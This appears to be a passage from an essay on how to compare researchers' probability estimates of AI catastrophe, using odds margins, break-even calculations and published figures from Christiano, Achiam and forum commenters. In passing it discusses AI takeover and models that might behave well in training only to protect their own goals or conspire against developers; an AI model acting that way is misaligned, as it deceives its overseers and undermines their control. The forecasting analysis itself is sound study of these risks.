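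People also round the probabilities they report. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari studied answers from a large American survey of older people between 2002 and 2014 in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (2018). Most answers were multiples of 5 or 10. About half of the respondents gave more precise answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. Giustinelli and colleagues therefore replace each stated number with an interval whose width depends on how the same person rounded other answers.

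Rounding can make it unclear whether two researchers agree. Suppose Tara says 30% and Umar says 40%. Their odds differ by a factor of 1.6, so they seem to agree. But if both round to the nearest 10, Tara could mean anything from 25% to 35% and Umar anything from 35% to 45%. The odds at the most distant values, 25% and 45%, differ by a factor of 2.5, so we can't say whether the two agree. If both have given figures such as 35% or 15% elsewhere, they probably round to the nearest 5. The most distant values are then 27.5% and 42.5%, and their odds differ by a factor of 1.95, just within the margin.

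That verdict applies only to what Tara and Umar believed on the days they spoke. If their figures vary as much as those in the experiments, we would need about seven independent figures from each of them to rule out a gap larger than a factor of two, even if their averages were identical. Hardly anyone has given seven, and someone who remembers their last answer will tend to repeat it. A single matching pair of numbers is therefore weak evidence that two people agree, but it is a reason to look further into what they think.

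### Statements from the same period

A change of mind can be far larger than this day-to-day variation. When Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the probability of extinction, the odds he gave fell by a factor of at least seven. Someone who compared his old estimate with another researcher's new one could have concluded that the two agreed when they never had.

The time between two statements also makes other differences harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. One question, about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median answer was 5%, and the audience's, before the event, was in the 40% to 60% range. AI had advanced considerably in the two or more years between the surveys. But the audience had also chosen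 to attend, the question had an extra phrase, and the answers came in ranges instead of exact numbers, so nobody can tell from the two medians how much of the gap was due to time.

Whether two statements count as coming from the same period depends on whether anything happened between them that would have given either person a reason to reconsider. Two statements made a month apart, one before and one after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, might be harder to compare than two made six months apart with no such event between them.

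If the dates are too far apart, there are a few things to try before giving up:

- Look for statements on both sides of the gap. If Tara gave 25% in 2024 and 30% in 2026, and Umar gave 30% in 2025, she was probably within the margin of his figure then too.
- Look for a stated direction. If Umar has since written that he is more worried, his old figure is a lower limit on his present one.
- Look for comments on the events in between. If Tara has written that a particular result didn't change her mind, that result is no longer a reason to distrust her older figure.

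If none of these is available, we can widen the older range. We can only guess how much to widen it, so we should check whether the verdict stays the same across several guesses. It usually won't, and we should then record that we don't know whether the two researchers share a view.

### Equal averages

Even exact figures from the same day can match by coincidence. In another invented example, Vera and Walid each consider an easy world, with a 10% chance of misalignment, and a hard world, with a 90% chance. Walid also considers a medium world, with a 50% chance.

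| | Easy (10%) | Medium (50%) | Hard (90%) | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Walid | 10% | 80% | 10% | 50% |

Now suppose they learn that the easy world is ruled out. Vera has only the hard world left, so her *d* rises to 90%. Walid divides his remaining 90% between the other two:

(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.9 = 0.54

Walid's *d* has barely changed, and their odds now differ by a factor of more than seven. If the hard world had been ruled out instead, Vera's *d* would have dropped to 10% and Walid's to about 46%.

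Real evidence is seldom this decisive, but weaker evidence can also move two people's estimates apart. Suppose an experiment gives a result that is twice as likely in the medium world as in the easy one, and three times as likely in the hard one. Vera's *d* rises to 70% and Walid's to 54%, so their odds now differ by almost the full margin of two. A third person might say 50% without having any distribution over these worlds in mind. Giustinelli and colleagues mention a hypothesis that some survey respondents answer 50% to signal that they don't know.

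Vera and Walid are still a fair test of the claim that *d* alone determines how people rank the risks. They can't be used to refute the claim that a person's whole view of the difficulty determines the ranking. They are also a poor pair if the ranking is by priority for work, because Vera has a strong reason to find out which world we are in before she chooses what to work on, while Walid can start preparing for the world of medium difficulty.

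### Asking for more than a number

Vera and Walid reached the same number from different beliefs, so we need questions that would distinguish their views. We can ask them for their reasons and how they would respond to new evidence. If they are willing, we can also ask each to describe the other's view.

Comparing reasons is the easiest of these because we can do it from published work, although the reading may take days. We list each person's reasons for expecting success and failure, and how much weight they give each one. Vera might say that everything depends on whether good behaviour carries over to systems smarter than we are. Walid might list a dozen separate problems and expect developers to solve about half of them. The comparison can give a false match if two people cite the same facts but weigh them differently, as Hubinger and Leike do with the improvement in Anthropic's models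 during 2025. It can also give a false mismatch, because people leave out reasons their readers already accept. Two people with quite different reasons may still have the same *d*, which is all some claims require.

To compare how they respond to evidence, we choose a few possible results and ask both people what their *d* would be after each one. This takes each person an hour or two, unless they have already published conditional forecasts. We then compare the answers in odds, using the same margin. We can also check each person's answers, because their values of *d* after the possible results, weighted by how likely they think each result is, should average to their current *d*. For example, the figures that Riley gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's study (30% at the start, then 15% or about 34%) are consistent only if Riley put the chance of dropping to 15% at about a fifth.

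The choice of results matters a great deal, because two people who wouldn't react to a result pass the test without showing that they share anything. Good questions are hard to find, and even the best one in that study was expected to remove only 5% of the gap between a typical pair. For Vera and Walid, we would want a result that separates the easy world from the hard one. People may also be wrong about how they would react, particularly to something they have never seriously imagined.

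The last test is to have each person write down the other's view, including the system, the effort, the standard of success, the main reasons and a guess at the number. The other person then says whether they would sign it. This test takes the most effort, since both people have to take part and may need several attempts, and we can't do it for them from their published work. But it is the best protection against two people using the same words for different things. Shah would have failed it when he misjudged Ngo's p(doom), which Ngo cleared up in one reply. If both people are available, it makes sense to start with this test, because comparing their reasons is of little use if they are answering different questions.

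A successful paraphrase shows that two people understand each other, but they may still disagree. Carlsmith answered Soares's objections in detail, yet their overall estimates remained far apart. A polite researcher may also approve a description that is too vague to be wrong, so we should insist on the number. Someone may also share a view completely but be bad at putting it into words, so a failed paraphrase is a reason to try again before concluding that the two people disagree.

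## Testing whether a difference in ranking hides a difference about difficulty

Suppose A's and B's values of *d*, the chance that powerful AI ends up misaligned, are close enough to count as shared, but A ranks misalignment above misuse and B ranks misuse above misalignment. The reason could be a belief unrelated to alignment, or it could be the small gap in *d*. We can often tell which by working out how far B's *d* would have to move to reverse B's ranking.

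### Rival explanations

A and B could have exactly the same *d* and still rank the risks differently for any of these reasons:

- B thinks that more people will try to cause a catastrophe with obedient AI, or that it will be harder to stop them.
- B thinks that misaligned AI would do less damage than A expects, or that misuse would do more.
- B expects powerful AI to arrive later.
- B agrees with A about what would happen, but has different values.
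- B ranks the risks by where extra work would help most, and A ranks them by likelihood.

Timelines affect the ranking because people can misuse AI that is too weak to take over. Suppose A and B both think there is a 5% chance of a misuse catastrophe by 2040, all of it from weaker AI. They agree that powerful AI, once built, brings a 15% risk of catastrophe from misalignment. A thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody will build it by 2040, so A's estimate of the misalignment risk by then is 0.90 × 0.15, or 13.5%. B thinks the chance is 20%, so B's estimate is 3%. They rank the two risks up to 2040 in opposite orders, though they agree about how dangerous powerful AI would be.

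Different values can have the same effect. Suppose both researchers put misalignment at 15% and misuse at 10%, but B considers an AI takeover only half as bad as a permanent human dictatorship, because the AI systems might build a civilisation worth having. Weighting each probability by how bad B thinks the outcome is gives 7.5 for misalignment and 10 for misuse, so B ranks misuse first.

A ranking by priority can differ even more from the probabilities. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak argued that technical means alone cannot prevent AI from enabling mass surveillance or strengthening authoritarian governments. Someone who agrees might leave misalignment to technical researchers and work harder on politics, even if they consider misalignment the greater danger. Others put off work on a danger they take seriously because they can't yet foresee how AI would acquire the abilities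 that create it.

### Break-even difficulty

Once powerful AI exists, the risk from misalignment is *d* × *c*, where *c* is the chance of catastrophe if the AI is misaligned. We set this equal to the person's misuse risk, also given powerful AI, and solve for *d*:

break-even *d* = misuse risk / *c*

Anyone who ranks the risks by likelihood should put misalignment first if their *d* is above this value and misuse first if it is below.

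Suppose A and B both say that *d* is 30% and *c* is 50%, so both put the risk from misalignment at 15%. If B puts the risk from misuse at 20%, B's break-even *d* is 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%. B's stated 30% is below that, so B ranks misuse first. If A puts the risk from misuse at 5%, A's break-even *d* is only 10%, so A ranks misalignment first. Their different estimates of misuse explain the different rankings, and we need not suspect a hidden disagreement about alignment.

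Suppose B puts misuse at 10% and still calls it the more likely catastrophe. The break-even *d* is then 20%. If B's other numbers are right, B's *d* must be below 20%, although B said 30%. A and B would then differ about difficulty, which would explain the difference in ranking. But the odds of 30% are only 1.7 times the odds of 20%, which is within our margin of a factor of two, so B might easily have said 19% on another day. The case is undecided, and we can't use the pair as a counterexample.

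| B's misuse risk | Break-even *d* | Distance from 30%, in odds | What we can conclude if B ranks misuse first by likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | Factor of 1.6 | B's numbers explain the ranking |
| 10% | 20% | Factor of 1.7 | Undecided |
| 5% | 10% | Factor of 3.9 | We have probably misread something |

In the last row, ordinary variation in B's *d* is no longer a good explanation. We should ask B about the misuse figure and about *c*, which would have to be below 17% for the ranking to make sense. B may instead have been ranking by severity or priority.

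The 20% row counts as explained even though the break-even value is within the margin. If B's real *d* were below 30%, B would have even more reason to rank misuse first. If it were 45%, B's numbers would no longer produce B's ranking, but B would also think alignment was harder than A does, so a lower *d* could not explain why B fears misuse more.

The result also depends on *c*, which people state less often than a p(doom). With misuse at 20%, a *c* of 25% gives a break-even *d* of 80%, while a *c* of 75% gives 27%, just below B's stated 30%. If we know only that B's *c* is in that range, we can't be sure B's numbers explain the ranking. If someone's *c* is lower than their misuse risk, the break-even *d* is above 100%, so they would rank misuse first however hard they thought alignment was. For example, a *c* of 10% gives a break-even *d* of 200%.

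A change in *d* may also change the misuse risk, since people can't carry out a plan with AI that won't follow it. To see how much this matters, suppose that every misuse catastrophe requires aligned AI, and call the chance of one, given aligned AI, *u*. The misuse risk is then (1 − *d*) × *u*, and the two risks are equal when

*d* / (1 − *d*) = *u* / *c*

The left side is the odds of misalignment. B's 10% for misuse, with *d* at 30%, implies a *u* of 0.10 / 0.70, or 14%. Dividing by 0.50 gives odds of 0.29, so the break-even *d* is 22%, compared with 20% from the simple formula. For a misuse risk of 20%, the break-even *d* is 36% instead of 40%. Neither change affects the verdict, so the simple formula is usually good enough unless the person's *d* is very close to the break-even value.

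B's estimates of the two risks have to be for the same outcome. If the misalignment estimate is for takeover and the misuse estimate is for any attack that kills a million people, B may rank misuse first only because it has a lower threshold. We also need to count cases that involve both risks only once, such as a misaligned system that recruits a terrorist.

The test only checks whether B's ranking follows from B's own estimates, so those estimates don't need to be accurate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI kills off humanity.

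### An example with published numbers

One blogger, who is not an AI researcher, has published enough estimates to run the test. He gave them in a review of the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, and revised one in January 2026. He estimates a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about an 8% chance that AI will be used in the near future to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

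The 2.6% is the product of five steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | His probability | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligent agents | 90% | *b* |
| Roughly today's methods fail to align them | 30% | *d* |
| More sophisticated methods fail too | 30% | *d* |
| People do not shut the AI down after a near miss | 40% | *c* |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | *c* |

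His *d* is therefore 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%, and his *c* is 0.40 × 0.80, or 32%. The 8% is a total, so we divide it by his *b* to get the risk given powerful AI, which assumes that these other catastrophes require powerful AI too:

0.08 / 0.90 = 0.089

break-even *d* = 0.089 / 0.32 = 0.28

His *d* would have to rise from 9% to 28% before he ranked misalignment first. That is about three times as high, and nearly four times as high in odds. Both are well outside the factor-of-two margin, so a little noise in his view of alignment would not reverse his ranking.

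A large change of mind about today's methods would reverse the order of his risks. By his account, Yudkowsky and Soares see about a 0% chance that those methods will avoid catastrophic misalignment, whereas he gives 70%. If he came to agree with them about that but kept his hopes for more sophisticated methods, his *d* would be 30%. His misalignment risk would then be 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.32, or 8.6%, slightly above his 8% for the other catastrophes. A higher *c* alone could hardly reverse the order, because with *d* at 9%, his *c* would have to be about 99%, meaning that misaligned AI was almost certain to end in catastrophe.

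His ranking therefore depends on his view of alignment, but equally on his 8% for the other catastrophes. Someone with the same *b*, *d* and *c* who put the other catastrophes at 0.5% would rank misalignment first and have a break-even *d* of about 2%. Such a person would make a good case comparison with the blogger, if we could find one.

The blogger's own figures are approximate. He says "maybe about 8%", and if he had said 5%, his break-even *d* would be 17%, barely outside the margin. He also writes that he wouldn't find a p(doom) nearer to 30% totally unreasonable. The 8% covers the near future, while the 2.6% has no deadline. Giving the 2.6% the same deadline could only lower it, which would move his *d*, *b* or *c* further from reversing the order.

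His definition of misalignment is a smaller problem. He counts only failures that would lead a superintelligence to kill or disempower everyone, so an AI with slightly wrong goals may not count. If a broader definition doubled his *d* to 18% and halved his *c* to 16%, the break-even *d* would also double, to 56%, and his *d* would still have to triple to reach it.

His ranking by likelihood differs from the other rankings we might attribute to him. He thinks most of the value we stand to lose is in futures that fall short of their potential, and he considers such futures a more pressing threat than extinction. Yet he encourages readers to look for jobs in alignment, so someone who had read only his career advice might conclude that he thinks misalignment is the most likely catastrophe.

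### The question put to Joshua Achiam

Most researchers haven't given the numbers this test needs, so the best thing to do is ask them. One reader tried this with Joshua Achiam, who had long worked on safety at OpenAI. In October 2024 Mowshowitz published *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, a collection of Achiam's dated remarks with long replies. Achiam had looked at a draft to confirm it contained no major errors.

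In 2022 Achiam put the chance that everyone would be dead within ten years at one in a million. He thought existential risk was real, but described a way it could arise without any hostile act by AI. People might ask a helpful, aligned AI to solve a scientific problem, then use the answer to build a superweapon.

In the comments on *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, the reader offered four possible explanations for such a low figure. The table shows which part of our formula each one would affect.

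| Possible explanation | What it would change |
|---|---|
| There will be no artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032 | *b* |
| Only AI much smarter than people could take over, and it won't exist by 2032 | *b*, for a more capable system |
| Misalignment would cause problems, but not extinction or takeover | *c* |
| A takeover is plausible but would not kill everyone | The outcome that counts |

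The reader guessed that Achiam thought misalignment could be bad but not existential, while another danger from AGI, such as new superweapons in a war between great powers, could be existential. This would be a disagreement about severity. To check, the reader asked for Achiam's probability of a violent takeover by misaligned AI, given AGI by 2032.

This is a better question than asking for a p(doom). The condition removes most of the disagreement about timelines. The question also includes takeovers by later, more powerful systems, so a catastrophe doesn't have to happen by 2032 to count. The reader defined AGI as AI at the level of top human experts, and misalignment as AI that conspires against its developers and their countermeasures. The outcome includes takeovers that leave survivors, because the reader thought a successful takeover would probably kill billions without killing everyone.

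Achiam had not replied in the thread by May 2026, but he may have answered on Twitter, where the reader first raised the matter.

Even if Achiam had replied, we would not have learned his *d*, because the answer would have been *d* × *c*, with violent takeover as the catastrophe. Also asking how likely AGI is to conspire against its developers at all would have separated the two factors.

None of the reader's four explanations is that alignment will probably work, but Achiam's earlier remarks suggest he believed it would. In March 2021 he wrote that "we'll get there" if AI developers adopt the safety practices common in other fields of engineering. In August 2023 he praised the film *Her* as a correct prediction of the future, and described its world as one where alignment by ordinary methods works well enough to avoid doom. These remarks point to a fairly low *d*, at least if developers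 make the effort. If so, his disagreement with the reader may have been partly about difficulty.

Another of his arguments could lower either *c* or *d*. In March 2023 he wrote that nobody knows whether most possible goals would lead an AI to seek power. If few of them would, a slightly misaligned AI might be harmless. This would lower *c* under a broad definition of misalignment, but the reader's definition doesn't count a harmless AI as misaligned, so it would lower *d* instead.

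The one-in-a-million figure can't settle the matter. It covers deaths from every cause, so it limits Achiam's estimates for misuse and misalignment equally and doesn't rank them. It is also compatible with almost any *d*. If *b* is 50% by 2032 and *d* is 30%, the figure only requires the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone by then to be below about one in 150,000. Someone could believe that if they thought AI would take much longer than ten years to kill everyone.

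The figure is also old. In November 2022 Achiam called the timelines and probabilities that others were giving far out of connection with reality, so the reader's first explanation could have been right at the time. It is much less plausible now, because *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, August 2026) discusses why he believes that society may already have entered an era of AGI without fully recognising it. If he uses the reader's definition of AGI, which he may not, he would now need a different reason for such a low figure.

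Achiam had also given a reason for his priorities that is mostly not about alignment. His undated post *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety* contrasts two pictures of the future. In one, small changes during a short window decide whether everything is saved or lost. In the other, many AI systems develop gradually, sudden events even out over time, and the most catastrophic outcomes are unlikely. If the second picture is right, even our best efforts now will barely change the far future, so near-term concerns matter most. He put about 10% on the first picture and 90% on the second. Someone with the same *d* who reversed those weights would have a strong reason to set different priorities.

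But even this explanation is still partly connected to difficulty. In the second picture, things will most likely be fine if enough of the scientific community focuses on safety, ethics and alignment. That is partly a belief about what such an effort can achieve.

### Circular explanations

Suppose B fears misuse most and has said little about alignment. If we infer from that ranking alone that B thinks alignment is easy, then using this belief to explain the ranking is circular.

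Suppose we know how ten researchers rank the risks but nothing about their views of alignment. Five rank misuse first, so we assume they think alignment is easy and give them a low *d*. We give the other five a high *d*. Difficulty now seems to predict the ranking perfectly, but it would do so whatever the ten believed, because we chose each *d* from the ranking.

The agenda in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) emphasises great-power conflict and rogue actors who use AI to hack or to make viruses. This emphasis could come from a belief that alignment is fairly easy, but it could equally come from an interest in national security, a high estimate of the risk of misuse, or a belief that governments can do more about these dangers than about misalignment. We would make the same mistake again if we inferred from the emphasis that all three think alignment is fairly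 easy, and then cited them as evidence that people who think so worry about misuse.

Achiam's jobs are no better as evidence of how hard he thinks alignment is. Mowshowitz at first mistook him for OpenAI's head of alignment, but he was its head of mission alignment. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, that team's purpose was to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In February 2026 the company made him its chief futurist. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam describes the role as studying how the world will change in response to AI, and the same newsletter introduces a paper he co-wrote on AI and international security. Someone could want that job whether they thought alignment was nearly hopeless or nearly solved.

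The reasoning can also be circular in the opposite direction. Someone who wants a counterexample might assume that two people have the same *d*, attribute their different rankings to severity, and then present the pair as proof that severity can reverse a ranking. Achiam's questioner avoided this by calling the explanation a guess and asking for a number.

The break-even test can become circular too. When B put misuse at 10% and ranked it first, we worked out that B's *d* must be below 20% if everything else B said was right. That limit comes from B's ranking, so we can't enter it in B's form and then report that B's low *d* explains the ranking, but we can use it to decide what to ask B next.

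If we only wanted to know what B thinks about alignment, B's ranking would be legitimate evidence, and we could give it a likelihood ratio, as we would a job or a signature. But to test whether *d* explains the ranking, we have to estimate *d* from other evidence. The safest way is to estimate *d* before looking at the ranking, using only what the person has said about alignment. Someone else can remove the passages about misuse first. If nothing is left, we should leave the entry blank. For Achiam, we would still have his remarks from 2021 and 2023, which suggest a fairly low *d* at the time but don't include a number.

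## A full comparison: Paul Christiano and three people who replied to him

Paul Christiano's estimates are a good test of the procedure because he gave separate probabilities for several bad outcomes and then discussed them with people who disagreed. When Filan (2021) interviewed him for the AXRP podcast, he was working at the Alignment Research Center on ways to align future AI systems with human interests, and had previously run OpenAI's language model alignment team. In April 2023, after people misinterpreted some numbers he had quoted on a podcast, he posted a list of his beliefs about "doom". Three readers replied with their own estimates.

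We want to know whether any of the three shared Christiano's *d*, the chance that powerful AI ends up misaligned given the safety effort he expects. None of the four stated a *d*, so we have to rely on their other numbers and their reasons. The list is more than three years old, so our verdicts apply only to what the four believed when they wrote.

### Christiano's estimates

Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, copied out the full list beside two diagrams of it.

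| Outcome | Probability | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build, and 7% from smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, and 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from takeover, 9% from the other deaths, and 15% in some other way, such as driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments |

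Christiano uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. The three rows overlap, so we can't add them, but we can subtract the 22% for takeover from the 46% for ruining the future in any way. That leaves 24% for the other ways, slightly more than the risk of takeover.

Someone could quote any of these numbers as his p(doom). On the Bankless podcast, he gave a 10% to 20% chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* quotes him correctly, but the headline gives only the top of his range. On his own list, he gives an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people within ten years.

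The comments help with several entries on the form:

- **Outcome:** By "most humans die" he meant that more than half do. He didn't say exactly what counts as irreversible. One of Young's readers pointed out that a single immortal dictator might rule for thousands of years and then mellow, or lose power, so that the long-run future is still good.
- **Time frame:** He thought almost all the risk of takeover fell within ten years of powerful AI, but said his views weren't precise enough to separate it from later risk.
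- **Effort:** The 22% assumes realistic efforts to avoid a takeover.

The estimates imply that at least half of all takeovers kill most people (11% / 22%). The share could be higher because the 11% covers only deaths in the first ten years, as another reader noticed. If a further 3% came from takeovers that killed most people later, the share would be 14 / 22, or 64%.

These figures set a minimum for Christiano's *d*. A system that takes over is misaligned, so he must have thought there was at least a 15% chance that the AI humans build would be misaligned. His *d* could be much higher if he expected many misaligned systems not to take over. He thought people would survive a takeover mainly if the AI cared about them a little, but an AI that takes over and lets people live is still misaligned in our sense.

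Christiano came closer to isolating alignment in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, where he put alignment "per se" at about "10% doominess". He was discussing how much of the future's expected value we lose by getting alignment wrong, so the 10% also depends on what misaligned AI does. It is compatible with the 15%, since the odds differ by a factor of 1.6, but it doesn't give us a ceiling for *d* either.

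We learn nothing more from his job. A reader asked how much more pessimistic he would become if every alignment researcher quit to play professional tennis and weren't replaced. He answered that his predictions had little to do with the alignment research being done at the time, and that he was just very unsure how hard the problem was.

### How much his numbers move

Christiano warned that he gives different answers on different days, usually without having seen new evidence. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, which are odds of about 1, 2 and 0.5. This ordinary variation reaches a factor of two on either side of 50%, which is the whole margin our rule allows. His highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of four, so our rule could count two of his own answers as a disagreement.

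Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. If the figures on his list vary as much as his example, he might have put the probability of takeover anywhere from 12% to 36% and that of a ruined future anywhere from 30% to 63%. One reader suggested that he report a range, or an average over many days, instead of his estimate from a single day. Either would have made the comparisons easier, although averaging would not have made the underlying impressions less vague.

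He also said that only the 15% was really related to his day job, and that he had thought about the other questions only in passing. He didn't recommend deferring to the 15%, and recommended it even less for the rest. The 24% for causes other than takeover comes entirely from those other questions, so we should put little weight on it being slightly larger than his 22%.

### The commenter with similar numbers

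One commenter treated "solve alignment" and "take over the world" as two tasks and asked which would happen first. Assuming one of them happens, the commenter gave alignment 60% and takeover 40%. The commenter also gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from misuse and a 33% chance that the outcome fits none of these categories. The commenter's totals were 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for a fine outcome and 33% for outcomes that fit no category.

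We can reproduce these totals by setting aside the unclassified third, taking out a tenth of what is left for misuse, and then dividing the rest between the two tasks:

misuse: 0.67 × 0.10 = 0.07

takeover: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.24

fine: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.36

The commenter's 24% for takeover is almost the same as Christiano's 22%, but the commenter puts only 7% on misuse, while Christiano puts 24% on everything besides takeover. The commenter noticed this too, and was more sceptical of catastrophes without a takeover because the world seemed so robust that derailing it would take active effort. At first sight this is just the kind of contrast a case comparison needs, because the two see the same danger from takeover but the commenter ranks it well above the alternatives and Christiano ranks it slightly below them.

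The difference in ranking is not reliable, because Christiano has no firm ranking of takeover against everything else. His estimate of the risk of takeover would only have to rise by about a tenth, from 22% to 24%, to equal his estimate for everything else. If his *d* were 40%, for example, his break-even *d* would be about 44%, and his estimates change by much more than that from day to day.

The two also use different categories. Christiano's 24% includes driving ourselves crazy and making unwise commitments, which are not misuse. Even if we count all 9 points for war, terrorism and similar deaths as misuse, more than 13 of his other 15 points would also have to be misuse to make it likelier than takeover, which seems unlikely given his examples. So both people would probably rank misalignment above misuse.

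We don't know whether Christiano and the commenter share a view of alignment either. The commenter set aside a third of the probability for unclassified outcomes, while Christiano set aside none. If we leave out that third, the commenter's probability of takeover is 0.24 / 0.67, or 36%. The odds are then twice those of Christiano's 22%, which is at the edge of our margin. If every unclassified outcome were a takeover, the commenter's probability would be 57%, with odds nearly five times Christiano's.

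The commenter's 40% depends on how soon AI could take over as well as on how long alignment takes, so it isn't a value of *d* either. Someone could give takeover a 40% chance because they think alignment is hard or because they think takeover is easy. The commenter added that the answer might depend heavily on decisions about deploying AI.

The commenter suspected that the similarity mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are. People who think a takeover is a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome have few round numbers to choose from. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of people who share Christiano's view of alignment would put takeover somewhere in the twenties, and so would 20% of people with a quite different view. The commenter's 24% would then raise our probability that the two share a view from 50% to only 60%.

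Christiano replied that his numbers added little to his basic stance. He thinks takeover could really happen and isn't an exotic scenario. He also thinks that by the time we have powerful AI, the world will probably be changing so fast that a lot will happen in the following ten years. He considers the world reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover "or other failures", because nothing outside it keeps it on course. The commenter apparently agreed with all of this.

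That agreement is weaker than it sounds. The commenter had just called the world really robust and doubted the other failures that Christiano warns about in his summary. Both could accept the summary because it includes no estimate of how likely those failures are. It also includes no estimate of how hard alignment is.

We therefore can't tell whether these two people share a view of how hard alignment is. We also can't use them as a counterexample, because they probably don't rank misalignment and misuse differently. To find out whether they share a *d*, we would ask both of them: if people build powerful AI and make the safety effort you expect, how likely is the AI to end up misaligned? Their answers would have to divide all the probability between aligned and misaligned, leaving none for outcomes they can't classify.

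### The commenter at 95%

Another commenter put the risk of extinction, takeover or disempowerment at over 95% if AI governance is absent or mostly ineffective. They thought that building transformative AI was probably somewhat easier than aligning it, and that things would almost certainly go badly without radical change in society. They found it much harder to estimate whether society would change. They saw the response to COVID and the race between AI companies as bad signs, and some reactions to recent public warnings about AI as small good signs.

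Christiano's 22% estimate assumes realistic efforts to avoid a takeover, so the large gap between it and a figure of 95% may overstate the disagreement. Christiano replied with estimates for other conditions, which show how the gap changes.

| What Christiano assumes | His risk of takeover | Gap from 95%, in points | Gap from 95%, in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic effort | 22% | 73 | Factor of 67 |
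| No effort to avoid takeover | About 50% | 45 | Factor of 19 |
| No effort, continued indefinitely, and nothing else goes wrong | 80% to 90% | 5 to 15 | Factor of 2 to 5 |

Assuming no effort narrows the 73-point gap by 28 points. The other 45 points would be disagreement if both people meant the same thing by "no effort", but Christiano was unsure what the phrase meant. He first gave 50% for a world with no policy effort, then corrected this to 50% for takeover by systems that humans build if nobody tried to avoid it. His comparable estimate with realistic effort is 15%, since the 22% also includes takeovers by systems that AI builds later. The second row of the table leaves out those later takeovers, so his total without effort must be at least 50%.

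"No policy effort" can also include a lot of safety work. Christiano thought it possible that companies would fix the problem because they wanted a good product, or because their staff and leaders were at least modestly concerned. He imagined police and armies using AI to enforce the law and win wars against competitors, but no wave of new laws against AI. Someone who imagined that nobody would even test a model before releasing it would give a higher estimate of the risk.

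The commenter then explained that the 95% assumed that whatever people tried would be insufficient for the actual level of danger, not that they would make no effort. This makes the figure very hard to use, because if people's efforts are insufficient, disaster is almost guaranteed by definition. The remaining 5% or less is the chance that we get lucky anyway.

In an invented example, Yusuf thinks there is a 90% chance that alignment is easy enough for companies to manage in the normal course of business. In the other 10% of cases, he expects people's efforts to fall short and agrees that we would then survive only by luck. He too would put the risk at 95% under the commenter's condition, but his total risk estimate is 0.10 × 0.95, or 9.5%. So we can't conclude from the 95% alone that the commenter thinks alignment is hard.

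The reasons behind it do. The commenter was fairly confident that a small team would eventually be able to create a superintelligence in secret without huge resources, perhaps within a few years, and that it would be "dramatically harder to align than it is to build". The commenter also thought that many of the people trying to build one wouldn't realise this. This goes further than the commenter's first statement, that alignment was only somewhat harder than building the AI. The difference could be because the first statement was about transformative AI and the later one was about a superintelligence that a few people make on their own.

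Christiano thought the gap between his 50% and the commenter's 95% pointed to a real disagreement, despite the ambiguity. He had very little idea how serious a problem takeover would be, and no argument had persuaded him that it was a strong default. He named three questions he couldn't answer:

- Will models behave well in training only in order to protect goals of their own?
- Will a model that has learned to answer easy questions honestly also answer hard ones honestly?
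- How much intellectual work will AI systems do for us before they are able to take over?

Someone confident that alignment is very hard presumably expects bad answers to most of these questions. Christiano had little sympathy for that confidence, or for confidence that the problem is easy or isn't real.

He also gave a useful measure of the disagreement when he said that anyone confident that the problem is real and hard to fix might reasonably double his probabilities of takeover. That would raise his 22% to 44%, still with realistic effort, and multiply the odds by 2.8. This gap is much smaller than the one between 22% and 95%, but it is still outside our margin of two. It is probably also a better guide to how far apart they were on the danger from AI itself, because it doesn't depend on what either of them meant by "no effort".

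The two therefore had different views of how hard alignment is. Their values of *d* almost certainly differed too, although Christiano's 50% only sets a minimum for the chance of misalignment without effort. He might have thought that misaligned AI was much more likely than that but would often fail to take over. To rule this out, we would ask both of them how likely it is that the first AI able to replace human labour will be misaligned if companies make only the safety effort they need to sell a working product.

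The question specifies the system and the effort, but leaves out what a misaligned AI would do and whether governments would stop it. If the commenter answered near 95% and Christiano near 50%, that would confirm that their views of alignment differ. If Christiano also said 95%, we would have been wrong about that, and we would look at whether they disagreed about what misaligned AI would do.

### The commenter at 80% to 90%

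The remaining commenter asked Christiano what to call the outcome he had put at 46%. "AI risk" seemed wrong, since by Christiano's account most of that probability didn't come from AI itself. The commenter then said their views were closer than they had seemed. The commenter put the chance of a ruined future at 80% to 90% and had thought Christiano's estimate was nearer 20% than 50%.

The commenter had perhaps heard Christiano's figure for takeover, or for takeover with many deaths, and taken it for his total. Using the same outcome for both people reduces the gap considerably:

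| Christiano's figure | Gap from 80% to 90%, in points | Gap, in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 22%, for takeover | 58 to 68 | Factor of 14 to 32 |
| 46%, for a ruined future | 34 to 44 | Factor of 5 to 11 |

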